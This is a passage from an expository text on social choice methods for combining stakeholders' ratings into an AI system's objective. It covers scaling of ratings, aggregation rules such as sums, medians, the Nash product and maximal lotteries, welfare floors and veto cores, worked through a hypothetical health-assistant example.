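One objection to range scaling is that it ignores every rating between a stakeholder's highest and lowest. Suppose there are ten objectives. One stakeholder rates five at 1 and five at 0, while another rates one at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. Range scaling gives both the same multiplier, but the first stakeholder's ratings differ by a full point in 25 of the 45 possible pairs of objectives, and the second's in only one. Variance scaling gives the second stakeholder a multiplier about 2.2 times as large as the first's.

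In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad an outcome can be, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range scaling makes the lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so her 1% confidence in the second theory is enough to rule out lying.

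Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then try to define "equal say" precisely. Their first argument treats each person's ratings as a point in a space with one dimension per objective. Ratings that are all equal have no influence, so a person's influence could be the distance from their point to the nearest point where all the ratings are equal. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone the same distance means variance scaling. If distance instead means the largest difference on any one objective, the same argument leads to range scaling. Their second argument defines influence as the expected benefit, by a person's own ratings, of giving that person slightly more weight. This also leads to variance scaling, but counting only the chance of changing the result leads to a different method that equalises the average gap between pairs of options.

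They tentatively conclude that variance scaling is best. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on the problem with them, is less hopeful and describes the search for a principled method as a failure in a certain sense. Wolfert, by contrast, claims that adding variance-scaled ratings is the only valid method. His argument shows that variance scaling preserves the ratios between differences in each person's ratings, but range scaling does too, so the argument can't rule it out. In his worked example, which combines three criteria instead of three people, both methods pick the same winner and differ only over the last two places.

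### How a candidate nobody wants can change the winner

We can add an objective D to the uneven example, where range scaling picks A. A's supporters place D as far below B as B is below A. B's supporters consider D exactly as bad as A. Everyone prefers C to D, so D cannot win.

The scale for A's supporters now extends down to D, which raises C to 0.9 and B to 0.5. The ratings of B's supporters don't change. The totals become 72.5 for B, 58.5 for C, 55 for A and 0 for D, so B wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Adding D halves the gap between A and B on the ballots of A's supporters, which halves their influence over that choice. B also wins under unit-sum and variance scaling once D is on the list. A supporter of B who helps draw up the list therefore has a reason to add an option that A's supporters would hate.

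Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show exactly when range scaling avoids this problem. Adding or removing an objective changes nothing if each stakeholder values it the same as some lottery over the other objectives, meaning that it falls within the range of values they give the others. D fails this condition because A's supporters value it below everything else on the list.

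One remedy is the measure proposed in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), which sets each person's scale using only the options on the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other option would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. D is not on the frontier because C is better for everyone, and leaving D out makes A the winner again. But if even one stakeholder liked D best, D would be on the frontier and could affect everyone's scale.

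Scaling each person's ratings to the options on the list also makes choices inconsistent from one list to the next. With only two objectives, all three methods reduce to a majority vote, because the scaled gap between the two is the same size for everyone. Condorcet's three stakeholders would therefore produce the same cycle as before, whatever their ratings. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this type can produce cycles when it sets the scale separately for each decision. They prefer to set it once, across all the decisions a person might face. That would also allow some decisions to matter more to one person than to another, but it requires far more information than any ballot collects.

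### Near-duplicate objectives

Adding near-copies of an objective has almost no effect on range scaling, because they usually lie within everyone's existing range, but it can decide the result under unit-sum scaling. In the uneven example without D, B wins with 37.5. If the organisers list two almost identical versions of B, B's supporters have to spread their total of 1 over both, so each version gets about 20.5 and A wins with 30.6. Duplicates have a milder effect on variance scaling. When everyone rates C at 0.8, a second copy of A makes each supporter of B count for about a tenth less than a supporter of A. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists indifference to cloned options as one criterion for judging a scaling method.

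As an earlier section showed, a near-copy of C can also make C win under the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models make this problem worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases can depend more on how developers sampled them than on what people prefer. Anyone using a language model to suggest candidate objectives should expect the same problem and merge the paraphrases before the vote.

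If people rate objectives on a fixed scale, where 0 and 1 stand for things that don't depend on which objectives are listed, adding an objective doesn't change the total ratings of the others. A near-copy of an objective also gets nearly the same total as the original. This assumes that people don't change their other ratings when they see a longer list.

### Fixing the scale with grades or anchors

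One way to put ratings on a common scale is to give the grades a shared meaning. A grade such as "I would stop using the assistant" describes something a stakeholder would do, so it leaves less room for interpretation than "poor". But the judges in the student paper competition had definitions of this kind and still seem to have used the scale differently.

Another way is to have everyone rate two anchors, reference outcomes that need not be candidates. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the general method, which sets a "good" option to 1 and a "bad" option to 0. These are usually each person's own best and worst, as in range scaling, but they can be the same two outcomes for everybody:

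anchored rating of x = (u(x) − u(bad anchor)) / (u(good anchor) − u(bad anchor))

For the health assistant, the bad anchor could be an assistant that gives a dangerously wrong dose for a common painkiller, and the good anchor could be one that gives the right dose. Suppose, in the uneven example, that A's supporters think the difference between A and B matters half as much as the difference between the anchors, while B's supporters think the two differences matter equally. Each supporter of B then has twice the weight of each supporter of A, and B wins. If the two groups' answers were swapped, A would win. Adding D would make no difference in either case.

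Peitler and Schlag give an example of how outside reference points can help. Four children in a kindergarten prefer option X to option Y because X gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. A fifth child has a fatal illness that Y would cure. If X and Y are the only options, range scaling gives every child a full point, and X wins by four to one. Adding an outcome for each of the first four children in which that child dies, even though these outcomes aren't available, shows that the extra toy is worth almost nothing to them compared with what the fifth child stands to lose.

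The anchors only work if the difference between them matters about equally to everybody. This is nearly true of a child's death, but it may not be true of a wrong painkiller dose, because a stakeholder who always checks doses with their own doctor might see little difference between the anchors. Dividing by that small difference would inflate all their other ratings, so the organisers should look for stakeholders with very small anchor gaps before adding up the results.

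### Comparing policies by how many others they beat

For a system that acts in a well-defined environment, developers can use the whole set of possible policies as a reference instead of a list or a pair of anchors. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, assume that everyone agrees on how the environment works but that each person has their own reward function. Adding up the reward functions has the usual problem that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total.

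Alamdari and colleagues score a policy, for each person, by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. To measure that share, they describe each policy by how often the system would be in each situation and take each action there. These descriptions form a solid shape, and the share is the fraction of its volume taken up by the policies the person likes less. A person's scores don't change if they double all their rewards or add a constant to them. Developers can add up the shares across people, which gives a version of the Borda rule, or choose the policy whose lowest share is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that each person prefers to at least about 37% of the alternatives, and that no higher share can be guaranteed.

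They tested this on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Ten simulated stakeholders each cared about some of the warehouses, and their rewards were deliberately on different scales. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well relative to their own best and worst policies. The index was 0.20 when the inspector maximised total reward, 0.10 with the Borda version and 0.06 when the inspector maximised the lowest share. With five stakeholders who each cared about a different warehouse, the figures were 0.44, 0.02 and 0.02. But the total used raw rewards, so the experiment shows the danger of not rescaling at all, not whether shares of policy space work better than putting each person's rewards on a range scale.

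The two methods can give the same ratings in small cases. If the health assistant's only possible policies are A, B, C and lotteries between them, a stakeholder who puts C at 0.8 on a range scale prefers C to exactly 80% of those policies, and one who puts it at 0.2 prefers it to 20%. With just these three objectives, the totals in the uneven example are again 55 for A, 53 for C and 45 for B. Adding D changes the shape of the policy space. A's supporters now prefer C to 98% of policies and B's supporters prefer it to 36%, so C comes first with about 70, ahead of B with 60 and A with 55. The method removes the influence of whoever writes the list, but the result still depends on which actions the engineers include in their model.

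Computation is a further limit. The warehouse model had 243 states and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions would require better algorithms. A chatbot that can write any text has far more possible states and actions than that.

### Values with no common measure

All of these methods assume that a stakeholder can put a number on each objective. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that such numbers neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Suppose a stakeholder cares about patients' freedom and patients' safety but has no rate at which they would trade one for the other. They can't say whether A or C is better. If they were indifferent, making C slightly safer would lead them to prefer it, but they still can't say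 which is better. They may write 0.5 anyway because the ballot requires a number, and that number will then be counted as if it were a measurement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer stakeholders to negotiate separate standards for each system, suited to its role. This is a good alternative when people can still negotiate, or when developers can build more than one assistant. It doesn't help organisers who have to choose one objective using ballots they have already collected.

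The organisers can, however, let people leave the trade-off partly open by answering with the ranges described earlier, also one of the alternatives Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list. They then need a more exact answer only if the two ends of the ranges give different winners.

Another reply is that a common scale can be a fair procedure even if it measures nothing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish between claiming that two people's best and worst outcomes really are equally good and bad, and treating them as equal to reach an equitable agreement. The second doesn't require any fact about how the outcomes compare. They suggest, more speculatively, that a government with no common measure for economic and environmental values could use the same approach to give them equal consideration. But equal consideration is still a choice, and someone who thinks safety should come first has no reason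 to accept it.

Scepticism about comparing different people's good may also be too strong. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*, calls the problem "epistemic not impossible", a difficulty in knowing how people's good compares. Aziz gives a guarantee that holds even if nobody can make the comparison. If an objective gets at least 90% of the highest total on the chosen scale, no other objective can be better for everyone by more than a factor of about 1.11, whatever factor you multiply each person's ratings by. This guarantee is weak when there are opposed camps, because every objective that is somebody's clear favourite meets it anyway.

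### Testing whether the scale decides the result

No scale is clearly right, so the organisers should choose one before the vote, publish their reasons, and then rerun the count under every other scale they consider defensible. They should also rerun it without any objective that everybody likes less than the same alternative on the list.

| Ratings of C | Range | Unit-sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
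| 0.8 from everyone | C | C | C |
| 0.8 from everyone, with D on the list | C | C | C |
| 0.8 from A's supporters, 0.2 from B's | A | B | A |
| 0.8 from A's supporters, 0.2 from B's, with D on the list | B | B | B |

The last row shows why it helps to vary the list as well as the scale, since all three methods agree on B only because D is on the list.

The organisers can also report how much the weights would have to change to produce a different winner. When everyone rates C at 0.8, C wins as long as each supporter of B counts for between about 0.31 and 4.9 supporters of A. A different scale would therefore change the result only if it gave one camp's ratings more than three times the weight of the other's. When B's supporters rate C at 0.2, giving each of them a weight of 1.23 is enough to change the winner from A to B, and the organisers should then say that the choice of scale decided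 the winner. They could also multiply people's ratings together instead of adding them. Scaling one person's ratings by a constant then leaves the winner unchanged, although the result still depends on where each person's zero lies.

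## Combining the ratings into a choice

The organisers can turn a set of ballots into a decision by adding each objective's ratings, multiplying them, or comparing the objectives by their median or lowest rating. These rules don't all produce the same winner from the health assistant's ballots, so C can lose even when everyone rates it at 0.8.

In the formulas below, u₁(x) to uₙ(x) are the ratings that the n stakeholders give objective x, on the common scale the organisers chose.

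### Adding the ratings

The total-rating rule picks the objective with the highest total:

total(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

C wins, as shown earlier. The usual justification is that a loss to some people is worth accepting when others gain more. John Harsanyi gave a more formal argument in 1955. He proved that the collective preference must follow a weighted sum of people's ratings if three premises hold:

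- Each stakeholder's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, so they value a lottery at the average of its possible results, weighted by probability.
- The collective preference obeys the same axioms.
- If every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective is indifferent too.

The third premise means that a lottery's collective value can depend only on its value to each stakeholder. The first two mean that a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries has a value halfway between theirs, for each stakeholder and for the collective. Only a weighted sum of the stakeholders' values, perhaps with a constant added, behaves this way for every possible mixture.

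*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the organisers still need a common scale.

Much of the dispute is about the second premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that it leaves no room for fairness. Suppose the stakeholders were split 50–50 and C were not on the list. A and B would each total 50, and so would a coin toss between them, so the premise requires the collective to be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing A. Many people would prefer the toss because it gives both camps a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that one camp still ends up with nothing after the toss, and that people who value having had a chance can include this in their ratings.

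The first premise is open to Sen's objection, described earlier, that values inferred from gambles also reflect how people feel about risk.

### The median grade

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, which compares candidates by their median grades. *Majority Judgment over a Convex Candidate Space*, by Yan, Swaroop and colleagues, defines a candidate's majority grade as the highest grade that more than half of the voters matched or exceeded. With an odd number of voters this is the median, and with an even number it is the lower of the two middle grades. In the paper's example, three voters grade a candidate "good" and three grade it "reject", so its majority grade is "reject".

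You can also find the majority grade by looking at every group that contains more than half of the voters:

majority grade(x) = the highest value, over all such groups, of the lowest rating anyone in the group gives x

For the health assistant, A's 55 supporters are such a group, and they all rate A at 1, so its majority grade is 1. C gets 0.8 and B gets 0, so A wins. The other 45 stakeholders could rate A anywhere from 0 to 1 without changing its majority grade.

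The main advantage of the median is that it only needs the grades to be in order, so the organisers don't have to convert words into numbers. Yan and colleagues also say it is more resistant to strategic voting. It still requires everyone to mean the same thing by a grade such as "good".

However, the median can choose a compromise that nobody likes or miss one that everyone likes. If the camps were exactly equal, the majority grades of A and B would both be 0, and C would win even if everyone rated it at 0.01. If one stakeholder then moved from B's camp to A's, A would win even if everyone rated C at 0.99.

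### The worst-off stakeholder

Another rule picks the objective with the highest minimum rating:

worst(x) = the lowest of u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)

A and B both have a minimum of 0, so C wins with 0.8. Supporters of this rule, which people often associate with the philosopher John Rawls, argue that nobody should have to accept a very bad result so that others can have a slightly better one. Applying the rule requires knowing whether one person's rating is lower than another's, but not whether their gains and losses are the same size.

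However, one person can decide the outcome. Suppose 99 stakeholders rate objective X at 1 and one rates it at 0.4, while everyone rates Y at 0.41. The rule picks Y, even though 99 people rate it 0.59 lower than X and only one rates it higher, by 0.01.

### Multiplying the ratings

The Nash product multiplies the ratings together:

product(x) = u₁(x) × u₂(x) × … × uₙ(x)

John Nash introduced the Nash product in 1950 for bargaining between two people, where 0 stands for what each gets if they fail to agree. Multiplying the ratings treats equal proportional gains as equally valuable, so raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8. This favours people who would otherwise get little, but much less strongly than the worst-off rule does. In the example with 99 satisfied stakeholders, the Nash product picks X.

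C wins for the health assistant, because its product is positive and the other two products are 0. But a single rating of 0 makes a candidate's product 0, so if one stakeholder moved C to last place, all three candidates would tie, as under fallback bargaining. Such a tie is likely in any large group that uses range scaling, since every ballot then includes a 0.

The table compares the four rules. The last column uses the earlier example with groups of 40, 40 and 20, in which most people rate C, their second choice, at only 0.1.

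| Rule | C at 0.8 | C at 0.3 | 40–40–20 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | C | A | A and B tie |
| Median | A | A | C |
| Worst-off | C | C | C |
| Nash product | C | C | C |

Three of the four rules choose the compromise, C, when everyone rates it at 0.8. If that rating falls to 0.3, only the sum gives a different result. Organisers who take the median of the ratings get the same result here as they would from a vote for favourites. If they use the worst-off rule or the Nash product, they get the same result as from fallback bargaining, which needs only rankings.

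### Choosing by lottery

The worst-off rule and the Nash product both do better if the organisers can also choose a lottery. If every stakeholder rates C at 0.3, a fair coin toss between A and B gives each of them more, 0.5 on average. The worst-off rule would then pick the coin toss, and it would pick C only if everyone rated it above 0.5. It would still pick a fair coin toss if 99 stakeholders wanted A and one wanted B.

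The Nash product takes account of the sizes of the camps. If the lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, and everyone rates C at v, a supporter of A expects a + vc and a supporter of B expects b + vc. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule maximises

0.55 × ln(a + vc) + 0.45 × ln(b + vc).

If v is below 0.5, C should get zero probability, because splitting its probability c equally between A and B would give each camp c/2 instead of the smaller amount vc. Without C, the best choice is a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, which is the same lottery as picking a random stakeholder's favourite.

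If v is above 0.5, the opposite change helps both camps. Taking a small probability e from each of A and B and giving 2e to C costs each camp e and gains it 2ve. The best lottery therefore never includes both A and B. With only A and C left, the two expected ratings are 1 − (1 − v)c and vc, and the product is highest at

c = 0.45 / (1 − v).

The probability of choosing C reaches 1 at v = 0.55, so C is chosen outright at that value and above. At v = 0.52, the lottery picks C about 94% of the time and A about 6%. At exactly v = 0.5, several lotteries tie, including the 55:45 lottery between A and B.

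The total-rating rule has the same threshold, but below it the rule always chooses A. At v = 0.3, the Nash lottery has an expected total of 50.5, compared with 55 for A, so giving B's supporters a share of the probability lowers the expected total by 4.5 points.

The same calculation works when the camps rate C differently. The Nash lottery picks C alone when A's supporters rate it at 0.55 or more and B's supporters rate it at 0.45 or more. This is the same as Heitzig and Simmons's test for a potential consensus, except at exact ties. In the earlier example, A's supporters rate C at 0.3 and B's supporters rate it at 0.95. The Nash lottery then picks C with 64% probability and A with 36%, for an average rating of 0.55 among A's supporters and 0.61 among B's.

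A rule that prefers such a lottery to both A and B violates Harsanyi's second premise. The organisers should use such a rule only if they agree with Diamond that giving a camp a chance has value in itself.

#### Lotteries from majority comparisons

A maximal lottery chooses an objective at random, using only stakeholders' preferences between pairs of objectives, not their ratings. For any two objectives x and y, the margin of x over y is the share of stakeholders who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery is maximal if an objective drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero over an objective drawn independently from any other lottery.

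If one objective beats each of the others by a majority, it gets 100% of the probability. Otherwise the lottery divides the probability among several objectives. Suppose X beats Y by 10 percentage points, Y beats Z by 20 and Z beats X by 30. In a three-way cycle like this, each objective's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. X therefore gets 1/3, Y gets 1/2 and Z gets 1/6.

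In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that the maximal lottery rule is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for lotteries. They also trained a language model on the preferences of a population whose rankings of three colours formed a cycle, and it learned to name each colour about a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning from human feedback, described earlier, finds a maximal lottery in the simplest case, with one prompt, a fixed list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Nash learning is unrelated to the Nash product.

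For the health assistant, A beats B and C by 55 to 45, so the maximal lottery picks A with certainty, whatever rating people give C. The method resolves cycles well, but it can't find a compromise that depends on how strongly people feel.

### Mixing objectives across decisions

If a lottery is held only once, the losing camp must live with the other camp's objective for as long as the system runs. An assistant that answers thousands of questions could instead follow A in some conversations and B in others. With a 55:45 mixture, A's supporters would get their way in 55% of conversations and B's in the rest.

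A fair share is harder to define when people agree on some decisions but not others. In *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (AIhub, 2024), Nikhil Chandak and Shashwat Goel summarise a proposal they developed with Dominik Peters. If a group makes up a share α of the voters, and its members all approve the same option in each of β decisions, the group is entitled to α × β decisions, rounded down. For example, two friends out of five who agree on three of five weekly outings are entitled to one outing. A weaker version of the guarantee requires at least one member to approve the result in that many decisions, and it can be a different member each time. A stronger version requires the same member to approve the result in that many decisions.

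Under this definition, A's supporters are entitled to 55 of every 100 conversations and B's supporters to 45. If both camps approve of C, using it every time satisfies both claims and gives everyone 0.8. If people approve only their favourite, the assistant has to split the conversations between A and B, and the camps average 0.55 and 0.45. So even a proportional rule can miss a compromise like C if its ballots don't record how much people like it.

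Chandak and Goel tested the idea on the Moral Machine data, in which people around the world judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. They had only about 14 answers per person, so they treated each country as one voter, with an average of about 200 comparisons. One model trained on everyone's answers behaved much like a majority vote. Separate models for each country, combined by proportional rules, produced less inequality and only slightly lower average satisfaction. These results are encouraging, but treating a country as one voter hides disagreement among its people.

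If a health assistant alternates, two users who ask for the same fasting plan could get different answers purely by chance. It would be better to divide the conversations by subject, roughly as C already does, so that the assistant follows instructions where the risk is low and minimises harm where it is high.

#### Weighting goals by votes

*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) tested another kind of mixture on a simulated traffic light where two one-way roads cross. Half the drivers wanted fewer stops and half wanted shorter waits. A controller trained only to reduce stops never changed the lights, so drivers on one road waited forever, while one trained only to reduce waiting changed the lights constantly.

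Korecki and colleagues kept both trained models and had the approaching drivers vote every five seconds. Each model scored the two possible actions, and the controller added the scores:

combined score of an action = (share voting for fewer stops) × (its score for stops) + (share voting for shorter waits) × (its score for waits)

When the vote was close, the controller tended to follow the goal whose score would have dropped more under the other goal's highest-scoring action. At four of six traffic levels, weighting the scores by vote share did better than using only the majority's goal. The two methods did equally well at the fifth level, and at the sixth, weighting led to fewer stops but longer waits.

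A single controller trained on an equal weighting of the two goals learned to avoid nearly all stops but left drivers waiting a very long time. Equal weights can therefore produce one-sided behaviour. The simulation covered only one junction and two goals, but its result is a good reason to test a weighted objective before putting it on a ballot as a compromise.

#### Averaging people's weights

If stakeholders can say how much weight they give each feature of a decision, the organisers could average those weights and use the result to rank options. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can leave a minority with no influence on the ranking. If 55% of people have one set of weights and 45% have exactly the opposite, the average points in the same direction as the majority's weights, so the system ranks every pair of options the way the majority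 wants.

They propose an angular mean instead. It treats each person's weights as an arrow and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all the arrows. In the 55–45 case, the two groups' arrows are 180° apart, and the chosen direction is 81° from the majority's and 99° from the minority's. If options are spread evenly in all directions, two people whose arrows are separated by an angle θ rank a fraction 1 − θ/180° of pairs of options the same way. The majority therefore agrees with 55% of the chosen direction's rankings and the minority with 45%. Under the same assumption, Baharav and colleagues prove that each group agrees with a share of the rankings at least as large as its share of the population.

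In this extreme case, though, the method meets its target by giving most of the weight to features that neither camp cares about. Agreeing on 45% of pairs may be worth little to the minority if those pairs are unimportant. In tests on three real datasets, all the rules did about equally well when people had similar preferences. The angular mean did substantially better than the ordinary mean on subsets that Baharav and colleagues selected for greater disagreement.

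### Choosing a model by its effects on people

A list of three objectives leaves out most of the systems developers could build. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a way to search over all models of a given type. They assume that every decision is a choice between two options, and that a person's value for an option is a weighted sum of its features. For example, one person might give freedom a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.

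Changing a model's parameters affects people's welfare in a complicated way, because the chance of choosing an option follows an S-shaped curve. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this by describing each model by its impact:

impact = average over decisions of (first option's features − second option's features) × (probability of choosing the first − ½)

The result is a list with one number per feature. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. The baseline for welfare is a model that flips a coin for every decision, which has an impact of zero.

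Welfare is now a linear function of impact. The set of all achievable impacts, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the impact space, is a convex shape with flat sides. Finding the highest weighted total of welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve routinely. Once the developers know the best impact, they can work back to parameters that produce it exactly or as closely as they like.

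Suppose half of the questions to the health assistant are requests for a fasting plan and half are about what a blood test measures. Compared with refusing, answering either kind of question adds 1 to freedom. Answering subtracts 2 from safety for the fasting plan and 0.2 for the blood test. A's 55 supporters care only about freedom, and B's 45 supporters care only about safety.

| Model | Welfare of each supporter of A | Welfare of each supporter of B | Total |
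|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0.5 | −0.55 | 2.75 |
| Always refuses | −0.5 | 0.55 | −2.75 |
| Answers only about blood tests | 0 | 0.45 | 20.25 |
| Also answers 20% of fasting questions | 0.1 | 0.25 | 16.75 |
| Random stakeholder decides each question | 0.05 | −0.055 | 0.28 |

The third model, which resembles C, has the highest total because each camp gets its preferred answer on the question it cares about more than the other camp does. Nobody had to list this model as a candidate, because the optimisation compares every possible way of answering the two questions.

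The last row is close to what ordinary training would produce. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when training and use involve the same mix of questions, RLHF on pooled comparisons has the same average impact as letting a randomly drawn labeller decide each question. The last row also depends on labellers always choosing the option they prefer and on everyone labelling equally often.

#### Limits on harm

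The organisers may want to guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare. This floor is another linear condition, so the problem stays easy to solve. In the example, a floor of 0.1 for everyone rules out the third model and makes the fourth one best. It also lowers the total by 3.5 points. The floor has the same effect as counting each supporter of A about 1.64 times. With that weight, answering and refusing the fasting question are equally good. The highest floor both camps can reach is 0.15, and choosing it amounts to using the worst-off rule.

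The organisers can set the floor in several ways. A floor of 0 means nobody does worse than under coin-flipping. Another lets each person lose no more than a fixed fraction, such as 5%, of the most they could have gained. To protect a group, the organisers apply the floor to its members' average weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a looser condition, under which people accept a personal loss if the gain to everyone is large enough.

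#### What the tests found

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried these methods on data from four earlier studies, in which people chose between kidney patients, recipients of donated food, language-model answers and groups of people in trolley problems. They estimated each person's weights from their choices and calculated how that person would fare under different models.

In the language-model data from 2,387 people, some people did worse than under coin-flipping, whether the model maximised total welfare, used pooled RLHF or followed a random person's preferences. Floors removed these losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose towards 0. Most of this fall came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

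The table shows how much less total welfare the random-person method produced than the best possible model. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people favouring each option, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17. The last column shows how often the estimated weights correctly predicted choices that were not used to estimate them.

| Decisions | Features | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Choices predicted |
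|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food recipients | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more. Compromise helps most in those cases, but a method that always follows one person's preferences can't choose a compromise that nobody ranks first. In theory the loss has no limit. But when people's choices were highly consistent, welfare varied least from person to person under this method.

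These figures depend on the estimated weights, and for the trolley problems the weights predicted choices only slightly better than guessing. Allowing for more complicated preferences clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys. In all four cases, the simpler model's decisions lost at most 4% of welfare, as measured by the more complicated preferences.

A more serious problem is that the estimates treat people who choose consistently as having stronger preferences. Adding up everyone's estimated welfare therefore gives consistent people more influence, whether or not they care more. Nobody asked the participants how much they would gain or lose under each model, so the tests show how the methods work on realistic data, but they don't show that people would be happier with the results.

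### Which rule to use

The organisers should choose a rule by its purpose, before they see the ballots.

| Purpose | Rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Get the most total benefit, on a scale you can defend | Sum | Imposes a large loss on one camp because another gains more |
| Use verbal grades without turning them into numbers | Median | Ignores how strongly nearly half of the stakeholders object |
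| Protect everyone from a bad result | Worst-off | Lets one low rating override large gains for everyone else |
| Share gains while taking account of numbers, where 0 has a clear meaning | Nash product over lotteries | May leave the result to chance, and changes if the zero point moves |
| Settle cycles when you have only pairwise comparisons | Maximal lottery | Gives a narrow majority everything, even when a well-liked compromise exists |
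| Give every stakeholder an equal chance of deciding | Random stakeholder's favourite | Never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first |
| Share out many separate decisions | Proportional mixture | Treats similar cases differently |
| Get a high total while limiting harm | Sum with welfare floors | Costs everyone a lot to protect a few people, or sets floors that no model can meet |

The sum is a reasonable starting point for choosing one objective that will last for years, if the organisers also publish each camp's average rating to show whether C won by overriding the majority. In the health assistant's case, both camps give C an average rating of 0.8, and the sum, the worst-off rule and the Nash product all pick it. The organisers therefore don't have to settle whether Harsanyi or Diamond was right, but they do have to explain to A's supporters why they didn't use the median.

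## Adding a line below which an objective is unacceptable

Choosing the objective with the highest total rating can select one that some stakeholders find unacceptable, and the ratings alone won't show this. On a range scale, each person's last choice gets 0, whether they mildly dislike it or would refuse to use the assistant. If 60 people rate an objective at 1 and 40 rate it at 0, its total is 60 even if all 40 would refuse to use the assistant.

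How much such a line matters depends on the decision. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example in which 100 people choose among three options. Sixty rank them *abc* and forty rank them *bca*. If the options are presidents, *a* is a reasonable choice, because 60% of the public would keep challenging *b*. If they are meeting times, *a* leaves the hall half empty, and if they are terms for ending an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the violence. A health assistant that 40% of its intended users refuse to use is more like the meeting than the presidency.

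### A ballot with ratings and a line

The remedy is to also ask each stakeholder i for tᵢ, the lowest rating they would accept. If they rate objective x at uᵢ(x), they accept x when uᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ.

As in any pass-fail vote, the ballot should say what the line means, for example "below this, I would rather have no assistant at all". Here the organisers also have the ratings, so they can see how far below the line an objective falls.

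In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues study ballots of this kind. In some of their data, voters rejected one candidate but accepted another they ranked lower. Dong and colleagues repaired these ballots by moving the accepted candidate up to the line. Organisers can avoid this inconsistency by having people place the line on the rating scale instead of ticking objectives one by one.

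The research is part of the project "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", which ARIA lists under Markus Brill, one of the paper's authors. ARIA's £59 million programme set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the behaviour of other AI systems against safety specifications. Someone has to decide how much risk those specifications allow, so ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for work that included voting and bargaining methods for people with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA has since cancelled its original plan to fund the machine learning for gatekeepers, but the paper's voting rules apply to any list of objectives.

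### Three reasons to withhold consent

Dong and colleagues ask which candidates a society should consent to, and leave the final choice among those candidates to a later step. They give three reasons for withholding consent:

- Too few people accept the candidate.
- It imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority.
- A clearly better candidate is available.

An approval threshold excludes candidates with too little support. A candidate passes if at least a share α of the voters accept it, where α might be 50% or 90%. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of rule that evaluates each candidate independently of the others and meets some basic fairness conditions. But a threshold counts 40 people who reject a candidate for unrelated reasons the same as 40 who all consider it the worst on the list.

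#### Moulin's veto core

Protecting a minority requires some way for it to block a candidate. Dennis Mueller proposed one in 1978. Each voter suggests an option, the status quo joins the list, and the voters take turns striking off the option they like least until one remains. Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to groups in 1981. In his proportional veto core, a group of s voters out of n can veto this many of the m candidates:

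⌈m × s/n⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up, so a group with 40% of the voters can veto slightly less than 40% of the list. The group blocks a candidate if it has enough vetoes to remove that candidate and all others except those that every member prefers to it. Moulin proved that at least one candidate always survives, and that no other way of assigning vetoes by group size can remove more candidates and still guarantee a survivor.

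However, the surviving candidate may be one that no voter accepts. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) give an example in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* with three voters and four candidates, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first voter accepts only *b* and *c*, the second only *b* and *d*, and the third only *c* and *d*. If each voter ranks *a* third and the other rejected candidate last, they veto *d*, *c* and *b* respectively, and only *a* survives.

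#### The disapproval veto core

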